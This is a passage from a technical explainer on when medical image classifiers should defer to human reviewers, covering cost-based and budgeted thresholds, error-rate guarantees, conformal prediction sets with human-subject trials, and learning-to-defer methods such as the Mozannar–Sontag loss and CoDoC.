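- Answer "malignant": 10 × (1 − q)
- Defer: 2 + 0.10 × (100 × q + 10 × (1 − q)) = 3 + 9 × q

Deferring is cheapest when q is between 3.3% and 36.8%. The table compares this with less extreme costs.

| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Answer "benign" | Defer | Answer "malignant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | q below 12% | 12% to 88% | q above 88% |
| 100 | 50 | q below 7.4% | 7.4% to 78.2% | q above 78.2% |
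| 100 | 10 | q below 3.3% | 3.3% to 36.8% | q above 36.8% |

In the last row, the model should call a mole benign only if the probability that it is benign is almost 97%, but can call one malignant when the probability of malignancy is 37%. A recogniser that always returns the most probable label would call a mole with a 37% probability of malignancy benign. Weighting the two kinds of error unequally therefore changes some of the labels as well as the threshold for review. Without a reviewer, the model should switch from "benign" to "malignant" when the probability of malignancy reaches 10 ÷ (100 + 10), or 9.1%.

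It is hard to decide how bad an error is compared with a human review. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that errors and rejections may come in different physical units, and Geifman and El-Yaniv ask what value anyone would assign to disengaging a car's autopilot. But every threshold implies such a comparison. If a hospital sends images to a reviewer who is 90% accurate whenever the model's confidence is below 0.88, it is treating one error as being as bad as 50 reviews, whether or not anyone there has chosen that figure.

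Calculating the highest price at which reviews are worthwhile can also help. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) does this for a whole deferral policy. In the earlier team-accuracy example, 100 readings produced ten more correct labels. If each error costs 100, those labels are worth 1,000, so the policy is worthwhile if a reading costs less than 10.

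### When reviewers can read only so many images

Chow's 1957 paper also solved the version of the problem that limits the share of rejected cases, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). When a reviewer can read only k images, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* ranks the images by how much a review is expected to save and defers the top k. It defers fewer than k if reviewing the rest is expected to cost more than it would save.

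Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 images a day and 150 of them fall below the 0.88 threshold, but its reviewers have time for only 60. If the reviewers are equally accurate on all 150, at 90%, the clinic should defer the 60 images with the lowest probabilities. If the 60th has a probability of 0.75, that becomes the day's threshold. The shortage has the same effect on the threshold as raising the cost of a review from 2 to 15 in the cost formula. Paying for one more review would therefore save the clinic almost 13 after the review's own cost of 2, and each further review would save a little less.

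*MPD²-Router* (2026), a system for glaucoma screening, is trained with a penalty for deferring to humans. After each pass through the training data, the penalty rises if the system has deferred more than its budget allows and falls if it has deferred less.

A system can rank a day's images only once it has all of them, but they usually arrive one at a time. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that balancing a reviewer's workload over a month is different from balancing it every day. Their system processes cases in batches and gives each reviewer a set number per batch. They tested it on bank-fraud alerts rather than images, with nine simulated analysts, and it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

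*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) deals with cases that wait in a queue. Content moderators commonly use a fixed threshold, which is inefficient when the numbers of posts and available reviewers fluctuate. The paper proposes weighing the expected loss from leaving a post to the model against the delay that reviewing it would add. In a clinic, such a rule might defer a borderline photograph on a quiet morning but leave the same photograph to the model on a busy afternoon. That uses the reviewers' time well, but it makes a patient's chance of a human reading depend on the queue.

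A fixed budget also lets researchers compare routing rules fairly. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) compared rules for programs that label every pixel of an image, and let each rule defer 10% of the pixels. A single threshold on a standard doubt score reduced errors by 14.7%. A rule that combined the same score with the model's confidence reduced them by 38.6%, and switching to a better doubt score as well raised the reduction to 43.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the rule. How much human work this saves is less clear, because a reviewer has to open the whole image to judge a few of its pixels.

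### Choosing a threshold to meet an error target

A hospital that can't agree on costs can instead set a target for selective risk and let the model classify as many images as the target allows. It can also fix the coverage and minimise the error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the model classifies an image when the chance of error on that image is below a threshold.

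A threshold chosen to meet a target average error rate usually allows a higher chance of error on individual images. Suppose 90 images each have a 1% chance of error and another ten each have a 10% chance. The average is 1.9%, so a model with a target of 2% can answer all 100, including the ten riskiest. A hospital that wants no patient to face more than a 2% chance of error needs to apply that limit to each image, which requires accurate probabilities.

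The hospital can only estimate the selective risk, using a sample of labelled images that the network did not train on. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best result, it may pick one that did well by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv published a procedure in 2017 that allows for this:

1. Sort the held-out images by confidence and put the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the images the model would answer, n, and the errors among them, k.
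3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate from n and k.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold so that the model answers more images. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time, and return the final threshold with its bound.

The upper bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would be just unlikely enough to rule out:

Σ (n choose j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ ÷ (number of thresholds tried), summed over j from 0 to k

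Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Dividing δ among the thresholds tried keeps the total chance of failure below δ. The search tries only about log₂ n thresholds for n images, so 5,000 images require 13.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001. The table gives the share of new test images that the model answered, counting only its first guess.

| Dataset and network | Coverage at a 2% target | Coverage at a 5% target |
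|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 21.3% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 48.8% |

The error rate on the test images was below the target in all six cases. The networks date from 2017, and a more accurate network would classify more images without human review at the same target.

They had about 5,000 held-out images for each CIFAR dataset and 25,000 for ImageNet. Gogulapati tried a similar bound on much smaller samples, with a target of 5% and a 5% chance of failure. The table gives the coverage on test images.

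| Doubt score | 250 held-out images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Softmax, entropy and distance combined | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Distance | none | none | 62.0% |

"None" means that no threshold passed, so the model would have to withhold every answer. Gogulapati's bounds had to hold for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size at once. To pass under such a strict allowance, a threshold needs at least 171 answers without an error, which is 68% of a sample of 250. The combined score failed because it had more errors among its confident answers.

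The allowance also makes the bound conservative. With 1,000 held-out images, the entropy threshold accepted 846 answers, of which 15 (1.8%) were wrong, but the bound on the error rate was 4.0%. If Gogulapati had fixed that one threshold in advance, the 95% bound would have been about 2.7%. Gogulapati suggests raising coverage by testing fewer combinations or testing them in sequence, but has not tried either.

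Some recent methods offer a weaker guarantee. *LEC* (2025) keeps the error rate below the target on average across possible held-out samples and next images. Suppose ten hospitals each set a threshold this way with a 2% target, and nine end up with an error rate of 1% and one with 11%. The average is 2%, so the guarantee holds even though the tenth hospital is far above the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure limits each hospital's chance of ending up above the target, which is the guarantee a hospital needs when it sets a single threshold.

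These methods also have trouble with selective risk because it can rise when the threshold becomes stricter. If the model withholds a correct answer, the error rate among the remaining answers goes up. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the average guarantee to such cases by measuring how much the result can change when one held-out image changes. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) bounds coverage as well as selective risk, so that a model can't meet its target by answering almost nothing.

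### How many images a guarantee takes

The upper bound is simplest when the model makes no errors on the held-out images. With n answers, no errors and one threshold fixed in advance, the 95% bound b satisfies

(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05, so b ≈ 3 ÷ n

A hospital needs about 3,000 answered images without an error to show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 15,000 to show that it is below 1 in 5,000. If there are any errors, it needs more images.

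| Errors found | Images needed to show a rate below 1% | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 0.2 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 31,500 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 52,600 |

These figures count only images that the model answers, so at 60% coverage a hospital would have to label 5,000 images to get 3,000 answers. If it searched 13 thresholds instead of fixing one in advance, it would need about 5,600 answers without an error.

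A model that meets the target can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5 in 1,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 3,000 images. A hospital that expects to pass needs either a larger sample or a model with an error rate far below the limit.

The sample for the skin classifier from the Korean emergency departments was too small to estimate its selective risk precisely. At a threshold of 0.80, the selective risk was 2.1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 6.5%. At 0.99, it was 1.1%, with an upper bound of about 5.3%. Even these bounds are too low, because the researchers set the thresholds using the same photographs.

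The number of answers needed to verify an error rate also depends on the formula used. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can be from its true value, to show that estimates of selective risk become unreliable when the model answers few cases. With 100 answers, the bound allows the estimate to be off by nearly 14 percentage points. However, Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to very rare errors, since it would require about 1.5 million answers without an error to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. The exact calculation that Geifman and El-Yaniv use would require 3,000.

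### When future images are different

All of these guarantees assume that the held-out and future images are random draws from the same population, or at least that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability distribution. Gogulapati notes that nobody can verify this even for CIFAR-10, where the held-out and test images come from the same collection. In a hospital, a new camera or a different mix of patients can break the assumption, and the doubt score may also be worse at ranking errors above correct predictions on the new images.

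Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across all patients. A selective risk of 2% allows 20 errors in 1,000 answers, and all 20 could be among the 100 patients with the darkest skin, giving that group an error rate of 20%. A hospital can calculate a bound for each group, but each group needs its own sample. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of ten groups would take at least 30,000 images that the model answered.

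A guarantee on answered images also does not limit which images the model refuses. Rabanser shows that someone could manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while keeping its accuracy high, and proposes calibration audits as part of the defence.

A threshold can keep the error rate steady when the inputs change. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions about short videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with six. At the same threshold, the error rate stayed at about 9%, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7% because more answers were withheld. Ortiz considers the drop in coverage too small, because the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9 with two thirds of the frames removed. Ortiz proposes capping the model's confidence at the level the evidence can support,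 but has not built a system that does this.

The more direct remedy is to keep checking the error rate during use. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) proposes labelling a random sample of images in each period and calculating an upper bound on the current selective risk. The bound remains valid however often the operators look at it, so they can act as soon as it rises above the target. This method removes the assumption about future images, but it requires continual labelling. A clinic with 200 answers a day would have to label all of them for at least 15 days and find no errors to show that the error rate in that period was below 1 in 1,000.

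## Giving the reviewer a short list of possible labels

When a system defers an image to a human reviewer, it can also send a prediction set, a list of candidate labels built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. For a doubtful rash, the list might be "urticaria or shingles", so the physician learns that the model gave cellulitis a low probability. The reviewer still chooses the label, so the list is worth showing only if it helps her choose better.

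### How to build the list

The usual method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book. It works with any trained classifier. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common "split" version:

1. Collect n labelled images that the network did not train on.
2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the softmax probability of its true label. A high score means that the network gave the true label a low probability.
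3. Choose α, the share of lists that may miss the true label. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k as the threshold.
4. For a new image, calculate 1 minus the probability of every label, and list each label that scores at or below the threshold.

The position k includes a small correction for the size of the sample:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Suppose the skin classifier's scores on ten held-out photographs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. For lists that contain the true label 80% of the time, k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9. The ninth score is 0.60, so a list includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. Photograph A from the earlier comparison of doubt scores had probabilities of 0.50 for urticaria, 0.49 for shingles and 0.01 for cellulitis, so its list is "urticaria or shingles".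 Photograph B had probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, so its list contains only the most probable label.

| Target | Position k | Threshold | List for photograph A | List for photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 0.60 | urticaria, shingles | urticaria |
| 90% | 10 | 0.85 | urticaria, shingles | all three |
| 95% | 11 | none | all three | all three |

With only ten held-out images, a 95% target would require an eleventh score to set the threshold. There isn't one, so the program has to list every label for every photograph. A useful threshold at 95% requires at least 19 held-out images.

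### What the guarantee covers

If the held-out images and the new one are random draws from the same population, the new image's score is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven scores. It is at or below the ninth held-out score in 9 cases out of 11, or 82%, which meets the 80% target. Papers on prediction sets use "coverage" for how often the list contains the true label, but coverage also means the share of images a model answers itself, so "capture rate" is a clearer name.

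Like the weaker guarantees for selective risk, this one is an average over images and held-out samples, so an individual hospital can fall short. With ten held-out images and an 80% target, about one hospital in 20 would have a true capture rate below 61%. With 1,000 images, about one in 20 would have a rate below roughly 78%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on samples that are too small, because the guarantee formally holds for a sample of any size.

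The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular image either. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee a given capture rate for each image.

The lists can also leave out the true label for every case of a rare class, even when the average capture rate is high. Suppose a clinic has 950 benign moles and 50 melanomas. If the list includes the true label for every benign mole and for none of the melanomas, the capture rate is 95%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the average rate held on test sets of tissue slides and skin lesions, but this doesn't rule out such a failure.

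One remedy is to set a limit on the most harmful errors. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) builds label sets to meet such a limit, then tests whether the data support it. It could certify a 5% limit in two of three imaging tasks and a 1% limit in none. The datasets contained too few severe cases to support a 1% limit, even with no errors.

### Lists that leave out rare classes

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) studied the problem in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, using photographs of 1,081 plant species. A few species have many pictures, but most have only a handful. The target capture rate was 90%.

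| Method | Average length of list | Species captured half the time or less |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |
| A separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |

Separate thresholds guarantee the target for every species, but they make the lists too long to use. A species with fewer than nine held-out pictures has no valid threshold at 90%, so the program adds it to every list.

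The adjusted method divides the probability of each species by its share of the training pictures. A common plant with a probability of 0.60 and a 5% share scores 12. A rare one with a probability of 0.02 and a 0.01% share scores 200, so it joins the list first. If the probabilities and shares are correct, no other rule with the same average list length gives a higher average capture rate when every species counts equally. The adjustment more than halved the number of badly covered species while adding one label per list.

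Ding and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of threshold. Moving 1% of the way from each species' own threshold towards the common one cut the average list from 780 labels to 7.6. The mixture guarantees a capture rate of only 80% when the target is 90%, although the measured rate was close to 90%. Another version gives extra weight to chosen classes. It raised the capture rate for 33 at-risk species, made the lists slightly longer and had no discernible effect on the other species. A hospital could give extra weight to its most dangerous diagnoses in the same way.

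The species counts are approximate because 69% of species had fewer than ten test pictures. The overall pattern was similar in a reduced collection with 100 test pictures per species. Ding and colleagues tested the lists only on simulated users. One always picks the true label if it is on the list, and another picks at random. With 780 labels, the first does well and the second is nearly always wrong, so the value of a longer list depends on how real people use it.

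### How people label images with a list

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 members of the public. Each person did one of three tasks with no aid, with the model's three most probable labels, or with a conformal set. In the image task, people saw an everyday object from an awkward angle for 0.22 seconds. The other tasks were to name the emotion in a Reddit comment and to classify a name in a Wikipedia sentence. The researchers matched how often the two kinds of list contained the correct label, so the lists differed mainly in their length and in whether the length varied with the model's uncertainty.

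The last three rows of the table give effect sizes, each calculated as the difference in average accuracy between two groups divided by the typical spread in accuracy between people.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy alone | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Capture rate of three-label lists | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Capture rate of conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
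| Average length of conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Three labels against no aid | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Conformal set against no aid | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conformal set against three labels | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the gain from three labels in the object task. In the emotion task, people got 55.4% right with three labels and 59.1% with conformal sets. When the researchers lengthened the sets from 2.49 to 2.77 labels on average, accuracy fell to 56.9%. This left fewer sets with only one label, the kind people used best. Neither kind of list consistently saved time.

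Making people more accurate with conformal sets is not enough reason to ask them, because the model alone may still be more accurate, as it was in the emotion and name tasks. In the object task, people were more accurate than the model even without the sets, and the sets improved their accuracy further. But on objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets, people tended to do worse with the sets than without them.

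*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to a hard recognition problem, with 1,000 possible labels. Its 599 participants each labelled 16 images, of which four were ordinary photographs and 12 had heavy blur, snow or frost added. Participants worked either without aid or with the model's top label, its top ten labels, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. The top-one and top-ten displays included softmax probabilities.

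On easy images, conformal sets were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. When easy images had added blur or weather effects, accuracy was 89.6% with the top label, 85.7% with ten labels and 79.5% with sets. On hard ordinary photographs, accuracy with sets depended on their length. When sets averaged eight labels, people were right 74.2% of the time, against 64.5% with ten labels and 55.6% with one. When sets averaged about 51 labels, people using them were right 52.8% of the time.

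The next table covers the hard images with added blur or weather, in two groups according to the length of their conformal sets.

| Aid | Capture rate, shorter sets (30 labels) | People's accuracy | Capture rate, longer sets (91 labels) | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top label | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Top ten labels | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
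| Conformal set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

People were right almost twice as often with sets of 30 labels as with no aid, but sets of 91 labels didn't improve their accuracy, although nine in ten of those sets contained the correct label. On the images with 91-label sets, showing the top ten labels instead clearly lowered accuracy, because the list usually left out the correct label and people often chose from it anyway. Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding predictions for images like these.

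Each group in the table contained only ten images, so the results depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked. The unaided participants found images with longer sets easier, whereas people in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues found such images harder, so the length of a set does not reliably predict how hard a person will find an image. The researchers also used the true labels to sort images into easy and hard, which a hospital cannot do with a new patient. Added blur breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. The sets still included the true label at a high rate here because they grew longer, but a different kind of shift could produce short sets that omit it.

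In both experiments, people were free to reject the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether they should be. The 2,751 participants labelled noisy photographs in 16 categories. One version of the system accepted only labels from the list, unless the list was empty. The other also let people choose "Other" and pick any label. People were more accurate with the strict version across the range of useful targets.

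Under the strict version, people always err when the set omits the true label, so its success means that people who chose a label outside the list were usually wrong to do so. That is less surprising given that the classifier was right on 84.8% of these images and unaided people on 76.0%. A physician who knows the patient's history may have better reasons to choose a label outside the list. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) estimates how many people would have been right alone but are wrong with the system. It also offers a way to keep that number below a limit and examines the effect on accuracy.

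### Equal capture rates can widen the gap between groups

A hospital might try to treat patients fairly by giving every group the same capture rate. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with 600 people on three tasks. In the image task, participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and then named the person's occupation. The researchers compared how much the sets helped participants across the age groups in the photographs.

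With one threshold for everyone, the sets multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.34 for younger people's photographs and by 1.08 for older people's. Separate thresholds cut the largest gap in capture rates from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6 by making the sets much longer for the groups that were harder for the model to classify. The odds multipliers then became 1.37 for younger people's photographs and 0.91 for older people's. The drop below 1 could be due to chance, but the gap in benefit between groups widened in all three tasks.

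The researchers recommend equalising the length of the sets instead. This conflicts with the remedy for rare plants, which lengthens lists to protect the classes the model handles worst. A short list that omits a rare cancer doesn't help a patient who has it, even if the list improves average accuracy. Where reviewers can work through longer lists carefully, including the correct label deserves more weight than it does in a one-second task.

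### What a reviewer should do with the list

Hullman and colleagues argue that nobody has defined the best use of a prediction set. A calibrated probability can go directly into an expected-loss calculation, such as one that sets a deferral threshold. A prediction set doesn't show which of its labels are more likely, so the reviewer has to judge that herself.

Suppose a physician expects 1/2 of rashes to be urticaria, 1/3 shingles and 1/6 cellulitis, and the set for a new photograph is "shingles or cellulitis" with a 95% target. Missing shingles costs 20 and missing cellulitis costs 30. Three of the strategies in the paper give different probabilities or ignore them altogether:

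| Strategy | Shingles | Cellulitis | Cheaper answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide 95% between the listed labels in line with prior expectations | 63% | 32% | shingles |
| Treat the listed labels as equally likely | 50% | 50% | cellulitis |
| Avoid the worst possible cost | – | – | cellulitis |

The first strategy also mistakenly treats the guaranteed average of 95% as the probability that this particular set contains the correct label. A physician with perfect statistical knowledge could do better by using how often each label is correct when this exact set appears. But if she also knew exactly how images relate to diagnoses, the set would add nothing, so it can only help someone whose knowledge of that relationship is incomplete.

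The theory is more settled for a reviewer who wants to limit the worst outcome. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that she should choose the action whose worst-case loss across the listed labels is smallest. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives a worst-case rule that also accounts for losses when the true label is outside the set. Neither result settles how a reviewer should minimize her average loss.

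The experiments show that people can benefit from sets without an agreed rule for using them, but they also support part of the criticism, because people used the sets in different ways. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 39% of the people who used sets reported looking at the predictions first, while about 23% formed their own view and then checked the list. If the benefit depends on the strategy, a result from one group of people may not carry over to another. In interviews, clinicians have described other uses, such as checking that a dangerous condition is absent from the list before choosing a treatment.

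Printing a calibrated probability beside each label would supply the missing information. Zhang and colleagues ordered their sets by the model's confidence but did not show the probabilities, and they did not correct the probabilities on their top-ten display for the blurred images. They propose comparing conformal sets with top-ten lists that have calibrated probabilities. Until someone makes that comparison, the trials are evidence for using short lists of varying length, but they don't show that these lists work better than calibrated probabilities.

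### When to withhold the list

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, treat the display of a set as a decision to make for each image. They define its value as

value of showing = chance of human error without the set − chance of human error with it

If people would be wrong 30% of the time without the set and 10% with it, the value of showing it is 0.20. If they would be wrong 5% of the time without it and 8% with it, the value is −0.03 and the system should hide the set. If the system can show only a limited number of sets, it should show them for the images with the largest positive values, as with a limited number of reviews.

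A person can label an image for the first time only once, either with or without the set. The researchers therefore used answers from different people, including those in the study by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, to train a program that predicts the error rates with and without the set for a new image. The program estimates these rates for an average person, not a particular reviewer.

On the noisy photographs, accuracy was about 77% with no lists and 85% with a list for every image. The program reached about 86% when it could show lists for up to 90% of the images, so hiding the unhelpful ones added only about one percentage point. Choosing images by the model's uncertainty worked less well whenever only a few lists were allowed, because a list doesn't necessarily help with an image the model is unsure about.

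Giacchetta and colleagues then tested the program with new participants, who each labelled 20 photographs and could see sets for at most six or at most 14 of them. Accuracy was 80% when the program chose which images came with sets and 77% when participants asked for the sets themselves. The limit made a bigger difference, as accuracy was 83% with 14 sets and 74% with six. No group saw a set for every image, so the study does not show that withholding some sets is better than showing them all. Displaying a set takes almost no extra computation once the model has run, so a hospital with a similar task would lose little by showing every set.

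Withholding the aid is more valuable when the aid does harm. In the same paper's test on fraudulent emails, showing people a single predicted label lowered their accuracy from about 79% to 76%, while showing it selectively raised their accuracy to about 81%. For images, the 91-label sets are the most likely candidates for withholding, but no one has tried the program on lists that long.

The researchers leave open which parts of the information to show, and why people sometimes follow advice less when they have not asked for it. Cresswell and colleagues suggest trials with experts such as doctors as a next step. All the image experiments here used members of the public and everyday pictures, so they did not test how much a list would help a dermatologist with a doubtful mole.

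## Training a system to choose between model and human

A threshold on the model's doubt ignores the reviewer's own accuracy, so it can send her images that she finds equally difficult. Suppose that a model and a reviewer have these accuracies on 1,000 images:

| Images | Number | Model's accuracy | Reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 98% | 96% |
| Blurred | 100 | 60% | 55% |
| Taken from an unusual angle | 100 | 75% | 95% |

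The model alone gets 919 images right. If the reviewer has time for 100 images, a good doubt score selects the blurred ones, because the model is least accurate on them, and the team gets 914 right. If she reviewed the images from unusual angles instead, the team would get 939 right. Reviewing both groups would double her work and lower the total to 934.

Okati and colleagues proved that the best rule for choosing between model and human needs an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy on each new image. Learning to defer gets this estimate from past images that have both a true label and the reviewer's label. Researchers call the reviewer an "expert", even when she is a member of the public who labels photographs online.

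### One loss for the model and the reviewer

Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag define the standard version of the problem in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. The loss is 1 for each image that gets a wrong label, from either the model or the reviewer, so minimising the average loss maximises team accuracy. A hospital can also include the price of a reading. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) does this by multiplying the reviewer's error by one constant and adding a second constant as a consultation fee.

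Engineers can't train a network on this loss directly. Training makes many small changes to the network's weights, each in the direction that reduces the loss, and a count of errors gives no such direction. The count changes only by whole errors, so if the score of the top label falls from 0.62 to 0.61 and is still the highest, the count stays the same.

They therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the count. A surrogate is consistent if the rule that minimises it also minimises the true loss, given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any rule. Earlier consistent losses of this kind covered only tasks with two labels.

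Mozannar and Sontag extended them to any number of labels by treating "defer" as one more label. A network for three skin conditions gets four outputs, and softmax turns them into four numbers q that sum to 1. The loss for one image is

loss = −ln q(true label) − r × ln q(defer)

where r is 1 if the reviewer labelled that image correctly and 0 if she did not. The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it pushes up the output for the true label. The second pushes up the output for "defer", but only on images that the reviewer got right.

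To see why this loss is consistent, consider many images that look alike. Let p(label) be the probability of each label for such an image and h the reviewer's probability of being right. The average loss is then

−Σ p(label) × ln q(label) − h × ln q(defer)

The weights p(label) and h add up to 1 + h, and a sum of this form is smallest when each output is proportional to its weight:

q(label) = p(label) ÷ (1 + h)

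q(defer) = h ÷ (1 + h)

The output for "defer" is therefore highest exactly when the reviewer is more likely to be right than the model's best label. In the next table, the reviewer's accuracy changes while the label probabilities stay the same.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Urticaria (p = 0.60) | Shingles (p = 0.30) | Cellulitis (p = 0.10) | Defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.44 | defer |
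| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.33 | answer "urticaria" |

Consistency is a weaker guarantee for a real network, which can represent only some rules. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) describes a later finding that minimising this loss may not lead to the rule that would make the team error-free, even when the network can represent it. The 2024 paper on realizable losses introduced a family of losses that are consistent in the original sense and, when minimised, also lead to the error-free rule if there is one. The 2025 paper extended these guarantees to several experts.

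### Joint training and added rules

The Mozannar–Sontag loss trains the classifier and the routing rule together, so the classifier can specialise in images that the reviewer gets wrong. The alternative is to train the classifier first and then add a routing rule.

Mozannar and Sontag use a task with two groups of cases to show the advantage of joint training. The reviewer labels the larger group perfectly, and the model can only separate labels with a straight line. A model trained on its own uses one line for both groups and fits neither, whereas a jointly trained model can leave the larger group to the reviewer and fit the smaller one well. In 200 simulated datasets of roughly this kind, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points, but only when the loss ignored the true labels of cases that the reviewer got right. With the ordinary loss, the two approaches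 were equally accurate.

They also tested the methods on CIFAR-10H, which adds about 50 labels from online workers to each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. To simulate an average worker, they drew one of these labels at random for each photograph.

| Method | Team accuracy | Coverage | Model's accuracy on answered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Separate estimates of model and human accuracy | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |
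| Simulated worker alone | 95.2% | 0% | – |

Joint training was 1.2 points more accurate than separate estimates, but it deferred 48% of the photographs, compared with 21%, so part of the gain may come from using more human labels. The figures imply that the simulated worker was right on about 93% of the photographs that the joint system deferred, compared with 95% of all photographs. A fully tuned network of the same type reaches 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without human help, nearly as accurate as the best team.

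A hospital often can't use joint training. It may have bought a product that it has no right to change, or regulators may have approved the model in a fixed form. Joint training also fits the model to a particular reviewer. If the model has learned to defer a group of images to her, it may label them badly when she is away.

Both approaches usually minimise total errors, which can hide a growing gap between groups. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on tweets, with a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. They measured the difference between the two groups in the share of harmless tweets flagged as abusive. This gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the reviewer alone. When a rule chose between classifier and reviewer by comparing separate estimates of their accuracy, the gap was 0.45, roughly double the classifier's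 own.

### CoDoC, a rule added to a finished model

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, the best-known deferral rule added to an existing model. Most of the researchers worked at Google or DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. CoDoC learns from the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. For a new patient, it receives only the score and never processes the image, so it works with a product whose internal workings are closed.

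The rule starts from the model's operating point, the score above which the model reports disease. It also uses a weight λ between 0 and 1, which sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears.

CoDoC then calculates the advantage of deferring at each score z. Below the operating point, the model would clear the patient, so deferring makes a difference only if the clinician would flag her:

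advantage(z) = λ × f(z, flagged | disease) − (1 − λ) × f(z, flagged | no disease)

Here f(z, flagged | disease) is the share of diseased patients who have a score near z and whom the clinician flagged. Above the operating point, the model would flag the patient, so deferring matters only if the clinician would clear her:

advantage(z) = (1 − λ) × f(z, cleared | no disease) − λ × f(z, cleared | disease)

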